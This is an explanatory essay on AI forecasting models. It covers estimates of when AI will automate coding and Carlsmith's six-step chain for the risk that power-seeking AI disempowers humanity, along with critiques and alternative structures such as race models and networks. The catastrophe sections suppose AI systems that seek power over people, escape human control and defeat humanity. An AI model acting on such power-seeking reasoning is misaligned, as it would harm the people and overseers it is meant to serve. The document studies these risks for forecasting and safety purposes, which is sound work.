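In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute AC requires, one based on coding uplift and the other on the leading AI company's revenue. The modellers give uplift the most weight, mainly because they find it easier to say what level of uplift corresponds to AC than how long a time horizon does.

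They start from a simple calculation. If the gain from AI, which is uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate, the wait is

months until AC = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where *u* is uplift today, *U* is uplift at AC and D is the doubling time of the gain in months. Kokotajlo's medians were 2x today, 20x at AC and a doubling time of five months. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028.

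The doubling time comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose average estimate of uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain (uplift minus one) grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which means it doubled about every two months. But Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the last estimate, was ahead of the company's long-run trend in capability. To adjust for this, the modellers used the later date when a model on the trend would have been as capable, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to other researchers who thought growth was slower.

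The threshold has a fairly small effect here. The full AI Futures Model gives an uplift of 32x at AC in the median case, and using that instead of 20x adds less than four months. The modellers prefer 20x because the full model doesn't account for companies using AI on coding tasks that AI does less efficiently than humans.

Today's uplift matters much more. If it is 4x, as in Anthropic's survey, the wait is 13 months. If it is 1.2x, the top of the range METR measured, the wait is 33 months, and at 1.04x, the bottom of that range, it is 44 months. These calculations all assume a five-month doubling time, although someone who believes today's uplift is lower would probably choose a different one. So the uplift method replaces a doubtful threshold with a doubtful estimate of today's uplift. That is still an improvement, because a company could measure today's uplift by randomly allowing or forbidding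 AI on real tasks, while nobody can run a comparable experiment on an AI that does not exist yet.

In the full model, the user enters today's uplift and its doubling time rather than an uplift for AC. These inputs determine the shape of the automation curve, and the model then finds the capability level at which AI coders would match the staff. The uplift also grows faster as AC gets closer, and AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Kokotajlo's overall forecast, which combines all three methods, had a median of November 2027, six months earlier than the simple calculation.

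The modellers fit revenue as an exponential function of the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. They expect revenue growth to slow, and their median estimate of the current rate is five- to sevenfold a year. They then had to guess how much the leading company would be earning when it reached AC.

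Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year and its revenue grows sixfold annually. It would reach $1 trillion in 20 months and $10 trillion in 35, so that guess can move the forecast by 15 months. Revenue is also less closely tied to AC than coding is. A company could earn a trillion dollars from customer service and still need its engineers, or it could reach AC and keep the system for its own research. Prices, profit margins and the share of compute that serves customers all change revenue without changing what AI can do. The three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, though they share most of the rest of the model.

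### Benchmark tasks and company work

A dispute from November 2026 concerns how well benchmark time horizons represent real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam compared these time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. He had already written a sceptical essay on self-improving AI, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

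Naam found that, at 80% success, the benchmark horizons of comparable models were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114. Naam also estimated that the best AI on 1 September had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

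An addendum to Naam's essay responds to the objections that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible.

The objection about the index matters because Naam estimated these models' horizons from their index scores instead of using horizons measured by METR, so an error in the conversion would change every ratio. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure is a true scale of AI capability, and that progress can look very different depending on the measure. This makes the exact ratio of 33 unreliable, but only an enormous conversion error would remove the gap.

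The objection about Anthropic depends on which outcome the model forecasts. AC concerns the *leading* company, so data from OpenAI and Google are evidence against an early AC date only to the extent that Anthropic's AI is no better than theirs at real work. Naam complains that Anthropic publishes too little to check this.

Impossible tasks could greatly shorten an AI's measured 80% horizon. Suppose an AI's horizon on possible tasks is 4 hours at 50% success and 48 minutes at 80%, but 15% of real assignments are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing. To succeed on 80% of all assignments, the AI has to complete 94% of the possible ones. On a logistic curve, that happens only for tasks of about 10 minutes, so the measured 80% horizon falls fivefold, while the 50% horizon falls only to about 2.6 hours. If more than 20% of assignments are impossible, the AI has no 80% horizon.

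OpenAI's results fit this pattern but do not prove it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which summarises figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If those hours are human working time, the 50% horizon is probably around two hours, many times longer than 12 minutes. Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. A single horizon for "research tasks" averages over such differences, but a company that wants to lay off its engineers needs AI to do the complex coding too.

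METR and Fortune also measure hours differently. METR's horizon counts the time a skilled human would take, and an agent can be much faster or slower. Fortune (2026) used the agents' own time when it reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Even if Naam's ratios are right, their effect on the date of AC depends on what forecasters had already assumed. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. A forecaster who took benchmark horizons to describe real work should add that delay, but one who set the required horizon at a year because benchmark tasks are easier than real ones has already allowed for at least part of it.

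Naam's other claim, that the gap is growing, would be a more serious problem if true. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Suppose an AI has a real-work horizon of 12 minutes and needs a horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, to replace a company's coders. That requires 7.6 doublings, which would take 31 months if each doubling takes four months and 61 months if each takes eight. Four months of data from one company can't establish the slower rate, particularly when its staff are giving agents harder assignments as the agents improve.

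METR has been trying to narrow the gap between its tasks and real work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published a day before Naam's essay, is an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continued exponential growth on some tasks but weaker results where the work requires judgement. For example, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. This supports Naam's view that easily checked tasks make AI look more capable than it is, but it does not support any particular ratio.

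Naam's evidence is a stronger objection to time horizons than to uplift. If AI struggles with real assignments, engineers get less help from it, and an accurate measure of uplift already accounts for that. The remaining worry is that employees may overestimate uplift.

### The conditions

Until August 2026, it was unclear whether the AI Futures Project's forecasts allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays. Its documentation implied that they did, but the modellers hadn't thought much about it, and some were explicitly assuming no such delays. They then decided to forecast when each milestone would arrive if development went as fast as technically feasible. Lifland's or Kokotajlo's dates from before that decision may therefore assume different conditions from their later ones.

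In the November revision, Lifland and colleagues changed the headline outcome from AC to SAR and assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This differs slightly from the August condition, because a fall in investment could keep development below the fastest feasible pace without anyone intending to slow AI down.

The condition makes the model easier to build, because predicting politics requires a different kind of evidence from predicting algorithms. It also suits readers who want to know how soon a government would have to act, but predicting what the world will be like in 2028 also requires an estimate of how likely a slowdown is.

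That chance is not negligible. Fortune reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown. But an industry-wide slowdown would be hard to arrange. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes three proposals that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented to employees, and predicts that companies will struggle to agree on any of them.

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of some milestone by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development. If there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay the milestone beyond 2027, the overall chance seems to be 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%.

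But this assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether progress is fast or slow, and rapid progress would probably alarm more people. If a slowdown happens in 40% of the futures where the milestone would otherwise arrive by 2027, and in only 2.5% of the others, its overall probability is still 25%, but the chance of reaching the milestone by 2027 is now 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. An examiner who removes the condition therefore has to ask how the speed of progress affects it. The forecast itself may also affect it. Lifland and colleagues published the November dates with a call to pause or pace development, and if governments and companies follow that advice, the condition will be false.

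Other forecasts have their own conditions. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption, which rules out a large war but not necessarily new regulation. Quoting their 2047 date beside one from the AI Futures Model hides the difference in conditions as well as the difference in the events being forecast.

### Restating the endpoint and recomputing

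An examiner can check all three choices by restating the endpoint as an observable event, listing the nearest alternatives and recomputing the forecast for each. The restatement has to name the company, the work, the measurement and the conditions, so that two people who disagree about AI can agree on whether the event has happened.

For AC, one version could be: "The company with the most capable AI gives equivalent software projects to its engineers, working without AI, and to its AI, working without engineers and using up to 5% of the company's compute. Over three months, the AI completes at least as much work as the engineers, at the same quality." A company could run this test. To write it, the examiner also has to decide whether people may write the AI's instructions, a detail that matters a lot and that a phrase like "fully automates coding" leaves open.

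Each of the nearest alternatives changes one part of the restatement. The threshold might be higher or lower, or the company might have to sell the system rather than just own it, or actually stop employing coders. The table uses the simple uplift calculation with Kokotajlo's medians. The delays of six months and a year are invented.

| Endpoint | Change from Kokotajlo's version | Date |
|---|---|---|
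| Coding uplift reaches 10x | Lower threshold | December 2027 |
| Coding uplift reaches 20x | None | May 2028 |
| Coding uplift reaches 32x | Higher threshold | September 2028 |
| Uplift reaches 20x despite a six-month halt in progress | Different condition | November 2028 |
| The company sells an AI this capable, six months after reaching 20x | Different event | November 2028 |
| The company employs no coders, a year after reaching 20x | Different event | May 2029 |

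The dates span 17 months. Kokotajlo's 80% range for AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, so these alternatives matter less than the uncertainty already in his forecast. The opposite is true of the survey, where changing the question moved the median by 69 years.

Recomputing can require more than a new threshold. If the alternative uses a real-work horizon instead of a benchmark one, the examiner also needs its current value and doubling time, because both may differ from the benchmark's. Sometimes the model can't produce the alternative at all. The AI Futures Model doesn't determine how long a company keeps employing coders after it stops needing them, so the extra year in the last row is a guess, and the examiner should label it as one.

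## Checking the chain of steps in models of AI catastrophe

Models of catastrophe have endpoints too, but the endpoint is usually a probability by some deadline instead of a date. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070. He focused on systems with three properties: they beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they would gain from power over people. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

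His argument has six steps, each with a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would seek it but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
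| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for routes that do not fit all six steps. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. He could have doubled the product by raising step 3 from 40% to 80%, or by raising steps 3, 4 and 5 by about a quarter each. Readers therefore cannot tell from the new total alone which part of the argument he had come to find more convincing.

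Carlsmith treated his estimates as tentative. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he said that low and high values for the steps gave totals from about 0.1% to about 40%, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He got all of these figures by multiplying probabilities for the same series of steps.

### What multiplying the steps fixes

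Multiplying six numbers gives the probability of one route to catastrophe. A user who enters 0% for step 2 gets a total risk of 0%, although Carlsmith thinks somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. He also mentions dangerous systems deployed by accident, and systems that seek power without all three APS properties. For these reasons he describes his estimate as a lower bound. He doubts that such cases make up more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI, but if they made up half, the total would be about 10% instead of 5%.

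The chain also leaves out catastrophes in which people stay in control of the AI and misuse it. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the risk of existential catastrophe related to advanced AI at about 12% and attributes half of that to routes other than loss of control. Comparing the 12% with Carlsmith's 5% requires first subtracting that half, which his model was never meant to cover.

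Multiplication also puts the steps in a fixed order. In principle this makes no difference, because for any two events

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

The order of the steps determines which questions people have to answer, and it doesn't let a later event change an earlier one. Suppose an AI causes $50 billion of damage and governments respond with strict rules. That would weaken the incentives in step 2 and make companies more careful in step 3. Carlsmith discusses such warning shots at length, but in the model they only lower the number he chose for step 4. Neel Nanda, commenting in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), wanted warning shots to be a separate variable.

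The chain also doesn't specify when each step happens, only that all six happen by 2070. APS systems satisfy step 1 whether they arrive in 2030 or 2068, even though arrival in 2068 leaves only two years for the remaining steps. Someone who expects AI early therefore has to adjust several numbers by hand, and nobody can use the model to calculate the effect of a ten-year delay.

Some steps may be missing because the argument takes them for granted. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and their premises from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Speakers left at least one premise unstated for 76% of the conclusions. They nearly always stated their forecasts but left about a third of their causal claims implicit. These percentages come from conversations and may not apply to risk models, but they are a reason to check what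 each step assumes about cause and effect.

In Carlsmith's model, the most important such assumption is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with many different goals would have reason to seek power because power helps with almost anything. He explains it in the text but doesn't make it a separate step. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this claim and that none of the leading defences establishes one. If Thorstad is right, steps 3, 4 and 5 all become less likely. A user can lower all three probabilities, but the model doesn't show that they fall for the same reason.

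### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages Trump had to pass and given each a probability of 50%, which multiplies out to 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky criticised this reasoning in *The multiple stage fallacy*, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

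Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI is likely to cause catastrophe, sees three mistakes in arguments that multiply the probabilities of a series of stages. People estimate the probability of each stage without assuming that the earlier ones happened. They treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. And they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so anyone who lists enough stages can make any event look unlikely.

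Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should reason this way, which goes too far. The probability of several events together always equals the product of their conditional probabilities, so the multiplication can't be the mistake. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate for cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) Yudkowsky had called an egregious example, replied that he had used conditional probabilities and had left out alternative routes because he thought one was much more likely than the others. He also asked for more evidence about how useful such estimates are before anybody called the method a fallacy. Gregory Lewis, who has used the method in forecasting, wrote in the discussion of Carlsmith's draft that good forecasters often break questions down like this. People tend to overestimate the chance that a dramatic event will follow from a suggestive first sign, and going through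 the steps corrects for that. But the longest chain Lewis remembered using had four steps.

Nate Soares applied Yudkowsky's criticism to Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Soares argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain at every step will end up with a probability near 1 in 2^n, where *n* is the number of steps. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two.

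Carlsmith had anticipated the objection and included a version with three steps. Its probabilities are 65% for APS systems becoming feasible, 35% for the alignment problem in step 3, and 20% for catastrophe given both, which also multiply to about 5%. This agreement is only weak reassurance, because he deliberately tried to keep the numbers consistent across the versions. The short version doesn't require strong incentives, so it covers everything in the long version and a little more. Its total should therefore be at least as high, but it is 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the long version, though the difference is just noise.

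Soares ran the same check on himself. His probabilities for the three steps were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six steps he chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He gave the incentives in step 2 a probability of 100%, so that step did not exclude any futures. The total fell eight points mainly because he answered more questions. It is easy to repeat this test on any chain by merging some steps, estimating the probabilities again without looking at the old ones, and checking whether the total changes.

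### Steps that share a cause

The first of Yudkowsky's mistakes can greatly change an estimate. In a hypothetical chain of six steps, each with a probability of 0.7, the probability that all six happen is 0.7^6, or about 12%, if the steps are independent.

Now suppose there are two kinds of world, equally likely. In one, governments and companies are careless and every step has a probability of 0.95. In the other they are careful and every step has a probability of 0.45. Each step still has an average probability of 0.7, but the probability of all six is now

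0.5 × 0.95^6 + 0.5 × 0.45^6 ≈ 37%

The total has tripled, although nobody has changed their mind about any single step. Almost all of the total comes from the careless world, where six steps in a row are quite likely.

Correct conditional probabilities give the same 37%, because each step that happens is evidence about which world this is:

| Step | Chance of being in the careless world, given the earlier steps | Chance that the step happens |
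|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 68% | 79% |
| 3 | 82% | 86% |
| 4 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 93% |
| 6 | 98% | 94% |

So a chain can handle shared causes if the later numbers rise far enough, but people find it hard to raise them that far. According to Yudkowsky, imagining that Trump wins the first four stages changes our minds much less than watching it happen. The right numbers can also look reckless. To match the prediction markets, Silver would have needed about 90% and 80% for the last two stages, and people who have read about overconfidence hesitate to write down 90%. In the invented chain, a forecaster who raises every number by only half as much as they should gets 22%.

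The cryonics estimate shows how hard it is to condition each step properly on the earlier ones. It has about 30 steps, and gives only about a 3% chance that freezing somebody and keeping them frozen goes well. One commenter pointed out that if this did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become large and successful, which would also make somebody more likely to develop the technology for revival. The commenter thought nine of the ten later risks would be lower in that case. It would be hard to look for such explanations at every step.

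Dependence between steps can also lower the total. If a trillion dollars of damage frightened governments into shutting down the dangerous systems, step 4 would make step 5 less likely. Carlsmith and Soares disagree about whether this would happen. Carlsmith could imagine research bans, and threats of war against countries that build large computing clusters, after a failed AI attack that killed 50 million people. Soares expects society to fail to act on any warning, as he thinks it did with the coronavirus, and thinks few AI systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but not of killing everyone. Carlsmith said he had some sympathy for the second point and had been thinking of revising step 5 to reflect a stronger link with step 4.

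His general reply was that some arguments really do require many things to be true. For example, if someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities. Using too few steps can hide how much an argument requires, just as using too many can exaggerate it. He agreed that a good argument should state any shared cause as a premise, and suggested fast takeoff and general incompetence as candidates. But he doubted that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with how soon AI arrives or how well society responds.

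Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, similarly argued in the draft's discussion that if one cause explains why several steps would succeed, it is better to estimate that cause directly. In the invented example, the forecaster would estimate how likely the careless world is, then fill in the chain once for each world. This takes 13 numbers instead of six, but the forecaster never has to imagine a long run of surprises.

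### How much of the disagreement the chain explains

Carlsmith doubted that critics who filled in his six steps would end up agreeing with his numbers and objecting only to his method. The reviews that Open Philanthropy collected let us check this, because most reviewers gave a probability for each step as well as an overall estimate, which they did not have to calculate from the steps. The table shows some of their answers, with steps 3 and 5 singled out because opinions on them differ so much.

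| Reviewer | Step 3 | Step 5 | Product of all six | Stated overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 75% | 95% | 44% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 75% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 65% | 50% | 11% | 12% |
| Joe Carlsmith | 40% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 50% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 15% | 30% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

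The products of the six step probabilities range from one in several million to 44%, so using six steps does not force anyone towards 5%. Carlsmith was mostly right that his critics disagree with him about the premises, but Kokotajlo is the exception. Kokotajlo's overall figure of 65% is 21 points above his product, and he raises the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern in his review. A user with his views could get 65% from the model only by entering numbers they don't believe.

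### Turning the chain round

In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe requires a series of events, and every other outcome counts as safe. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, starts instead from what safety requires. He puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at more than 90%, because he thinks many things have to go right to avoid it. In his view, there has to be a way of using AI that prevents disaster, and a leading organisation has to know of it and have time to carry it out. Researchers have to see every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. The organisation also has to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, notice warning signs, and keep its technology from leaking.

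A model's risk estimate can depend on whether catastrophe or safety is the outcome that requires a chain of steps. If catastrophe requires six steps with a 50% chance each, the risk is 1.6%, but if safety requires six such steps, the risk is 98.4%. A forecaster who knows nothing about the steps and assigns 50% to each can therefore get either result. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* makes the broader point that people can inflate a probability by listing many ways for an event to happen, just as they can shrink it by listing many conditions. Carlsmith also worded his argument as a series of ways to avoid disaster, but this doesn't solve the problem. Soares pointed out that this version contains the same chain, so its 95% chance of safety is just the original 5% subtracted from 100%.

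Soares accepts that his conditions are correlated, above all through human competence, since a society able to solve one of these problems could probably solve others. In the invented example, six safety steps at 0.7 each give a 12% chance of survival if they are independent and 37% if they share a cause. He says that the true chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate probabilities, and can't be lower than the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. This concession matters more than the list of conditions, because if competence determines whether each condition is met, the 90% rests on one judgement about competence and adding conditions hardly strengthens it.

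Carlsmith had already replied to a smaller version of the argument in the 2021 exchange. Soares had supposed, as an illustration, that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), for a combined probability of 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three. If it had even a 30% chance in the remaining cases, the probability of survival would rise to about 46%. Every such calculation should include a term for futures in which some step fails but the outcome happens anyway. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his own 5% estimate to cover them.

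Soares's list needs checking more than Carlsmith's. Soares says that some of his conditions trade off against each other, so that a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination. Carlsmith's steps 4 to 6, by contrast, are part of almost any story about power-seeking AI destroying humanity's future. Soares's list also leaves out a step. As titotal pointed out in a comment, it assumes that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, without stating this as a premise.

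Another dispute concerns what probability to start from when there is little evidence. Rob Bensinger told Carlsmith that a 5% chance of catastrophe is a confident prediction too, since it means being 95% sure that there will be none by 2070. Christiano replied that the two sides are not symmetrical, because most events as specific as humans building an AI that permanently disempowers them do not happen. Without a good argument for it, the event should get a low probability. This seems right, but it leaves open how good the argument is.

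An examiner can at least check the two chains against each other. A forecaster who fills in both should get probabilities that add up to 100%. If the catastrophe chain gives 5% and the safety chain gives 22.5%, the remaining 72.5% is probability the forecaster has left out or underestimated, though this check can't determine which chain it belongs to.

In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland thinks that Carlsmith's breakdown may bias people towards low estimates. The breakdown estimates whether humanity will avoid catastrophe by 2070, but the goal is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A world that gets to 2070 with dangerous AI and no solution counts as a success in the model, even though it is still in danger.

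### Adding a clock

An entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest on AI risk tried to measure how much one structural assumption matters. Its author, who had taught modelling in health economics, noticed that Carlsmith's model treats an out-of-control AI as a runner who only has to finish a hurdle race, when the outcome depends on who finishes first. The AI can no longer destroy humanity once humanity has solved alignment or been destroyed by some other disaster.

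The race model has three runners:

- **Out-of-control AI** goes through steps taken from Carlsmith's model.
- **Alignment** is a race to a solution so complete that the risk from out-of-control AI falls to zero.
- **Other catastrophes** include pandemics, asteroid impacts, permanent totalitarian rule and the deliberate use of AI to kill or subjugate people.

Each step has a probability and takes some amount of time. A Monte Carlo simulation draws the times and records which runner finishes first.

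Most of the numbers came from the author's 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. Respondents gave a 17.8% chance of catastrophe if somebody invents advanced AI, including 9.7% for out-of-control AI. Their median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on the wording, and their median for solving alignment was 2060. The author took the risks of other catastrophes from published estimates and assumed that advanced AI would certainly arrive before 2070. The author counted respondents who gave no date for alignment as believing it impossible.

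The risk from out-of-control AI was 9.8% in the model without timing and 6.7% with the race added, a fall of about a third. Both versions fixed each step's probability at its survey mean, so only the new structure could have caused the fall. Part of the lost probability moved to other disasters rather than to safe outcomes.

The fall comes mainly from the spread of dates around the medians. Suppose, for simplicity, that catastrophe is due in 2040, 2055 or 2070 with equal probability, and alignment in 2045, 2060 or 2075. Going by the medians alone, alignment always arrives five years too late. But if the two dates are independent, alignment comes first in three of the nine equally likely pairs, so a third of the catastrophes never happen and 9.8% becomes about 6.5%.

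If the dates of catastrophe and alignment move together, the benefit can disappear. Fast AI progress might bring catastrophe forward to 2040 and alignment to 2045, while slow progress delays both. In the example, alignment would then always come after catastrophe. The question about shared causes therefore applies to the dates in the race model, as it did to the steps in the chain. In the survey, about 20% of respondents put alignment strictly before catastrophe.

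Adding a separate alignment race may also count alignment research twice. A respondent who gives a 10% chance of out-of-control catastrophe has probably already considered that somebody might solve alignment in time. Carlsmith did consider this when he explained his 40% for step 3, noting that 50 years is a long time to make progress. Applying the race to such an estimate would reduce the risk again for the same reason. The race needs probabilities that assume alignment remains unsolved, and the essay does not show that respondents gave those. The change from 9.8% to 6.7% shows that timing can matter, but the exact size of the change is doubtful.

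The author listed several ways in which the race model is worse than Carlsmith's, and did not claim it was the better model. The race model can't represent the possibility that money or expertise limits alignment research more than time does. Governments might also speed up or cut funding as risks become clearer. Carlsmith's chain leaves such details out, so it is less likely to give a precise wrong answer about them. The race model is also far more complicated, and the author admitted that forcing dates into a chain of coin flips had produced an inelegant design that modelling textbooks warn against.

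The assumption that researchers solve alignment in a single step is especially strong, because it means their work gives no protection before that moment and perfect protection afterwards. Partial methods might make some systems safe for a while, or reduce the risk to a level that people accept. In an exploratory version, the author also counted it as success if researchers developed a reliable test for misaligned AI before anyone exposed an AI to dangerous situations. This change moved a good deal of probability from catastrophe to safety, and the author suspected that a convincing multi-step version could halve the risk again. But partial solutions might also encourage companies to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back, which would raise the estimated risk.

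A model that includes time can at least be used to study delay. In the race model, inventing AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved the risk from out-of-control AI. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses a simpler rule. He guesses that superintelligent AI would have carried a 50% risk in 2022, and that each further year of alignment research removes about one percentage point. The same delay would then cut the risk from 48% to 2%. Under his rule, delay stops being worthwhile when a year without superintelligence adds more than one point of risk from other sources. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001 points a year, so whether delay is worthwhile depends on dangers that people create, such as engineered pandemics. Both models let a user change the dates, but they differ on how much the extra years reduce risk, and neither has data on that.

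### Mapping the whole argument

Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) was a more ambitious attempt to replace the chain. Its researchers started from a diagram of the main disputed hypotheses about AI risk, published by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah in 2019, and expanded it into an interactive network. The network covered how advanced AI might arrive, how quickly it might improve, whether training might give it unintended goals, and how it might escape human control. Its arrows can connect one hypothesis to many later events and can lead to the same outcome by several routes, so users don't have to choose a single route.

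In the invented example, the network would have a node for "careless or careful world" with an arrow to each of the six steps. Anyone could then see the shared cause and argue about it. But the network shows this dependence only if the modeller thinks to draw those arrows. Without them, the result is 12% again.

Networks also need many more probabilities than the chain. The chain needs six, because it follows only the path on which everything goes wrong. A network in which each of six yes-or-no events can depend on all the earlier ones needs 63. If the events depend only on a single shared cause, the network needs 13, so the choice of arrows greatly affects how many probabilities must be estimated. MTAIR made much more progress on its map than on its numbers, and the race model's author believed that the project had ended after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

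More recent work on quantitative risk models mixes the two approaches. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks specific scenarios, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack, into parameters that experts can estimate, and compares the resulting risk with the risk without AI. Experts can judge a step in a cyberattack far better than a step in the disempowerment of humanity, though each scenario covers only one route to harm. The Bayesian networks that Jackson and colleagues favour can combine several routes and represent shared causes.

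Personal estimates still often assign a probability to each separate obstacle. *My p(doom) is 17.42. Here's why*, written after a series of incidents in which developers lost control of AI systems, gives a 30% chance that companies and governments will respond well enough to fix the problem. Its author has become more hopeful about this over the past year because the risks now seem more likely to emerge gradually than all at once. Gradual emergence would probably also give alignment researchers more to study and more time to study it, so other numbers in the estimate should change too.

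## Rebuilding a model with a different structure

The race model gave a lower risk than a version without timing, although both used the same survey answers. The main stress test for a structural assumption is to change only that assumption, keep the same inputs, and compare the results, as was done here.

It is easy to confuse this test with sensitivity analysis, which varies only the parameters. Take the repaired model from the first section,

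T = max(4 / g, s)

where *g* is the yearly growth exponent of effective compute and *s* is the number of years researchers need to find a missing training method. In a one-at-a-time analysis, the modeller moves one parameter and leaves the others at their defaults. With *g* at 1 and *s* at 2, the wait is 4 years, and moving *s* anywhere between 0 and 4 changes nothing. The modeller might conclude that *s* is unimportant.

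A global sensitivity analysis varies all the parameters together across their full ranges and estimates how much of the spread in the output each one causes, alone and in combination. Some runs would set *g* to 2. Compute is then ready after 2 years, so raising *s* from 2 to 4 doubles the wait. The analysis would therefore find that *s* matters when compute grows fast.

Neither method can question the "max", which assumes that researchers look for the method while compute is still growing. If they need the compute before they can start looking, the equation is

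T = 4 / g + s

and the same inputs, 1 and 2, give 6 years instead of 4. Only a comparison of the two equations reveals that difference. It can't tell anyone which equation is right, but it does show whether the question is worth arguing about.

### Kwa's simpler model

The simple timelines model that Thomas Kwa wrote for METR in February 2026 is the most useful rebuild of the AI Futures Model so far. It has 8 parameters instead of 33, and Kwa built it and wrote it up in about 15 hours. There are two equations:

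dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (H / (C × S))^v)

S is software efficiency, C is compute, L is human research labour and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. H is the effective compute at which *f* reaches one half. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, β sets how quickly software progress gets harder, and *v* sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

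The first equation divides labour by 1 − f because people work only on the tasks AI can't do. When AI does 99% of the tasks, each remaining task gets 100 times as much labour as before. Kwa assumes that the automated tasks never delay the rest.

Most of the differences from the AI Futures Model are deliberately conservative:

| Choice | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model | Effect on Kwa's date |
|---|---|---|---|
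| Full automation | The curve passes 100% | The curve approaches 100% but never gets there | Later |
| Research taste | A separate skill | Not modelled separately | Later |
| Capability growth | Time horizons can grow superexponentially | No time horizons; software efficiency starts out growing 5x a year | Later |
| Substitution between tasks | A little | None | Later |
| Labour and compute | CES, slight complements | Cobb-Douglas | Earlier |

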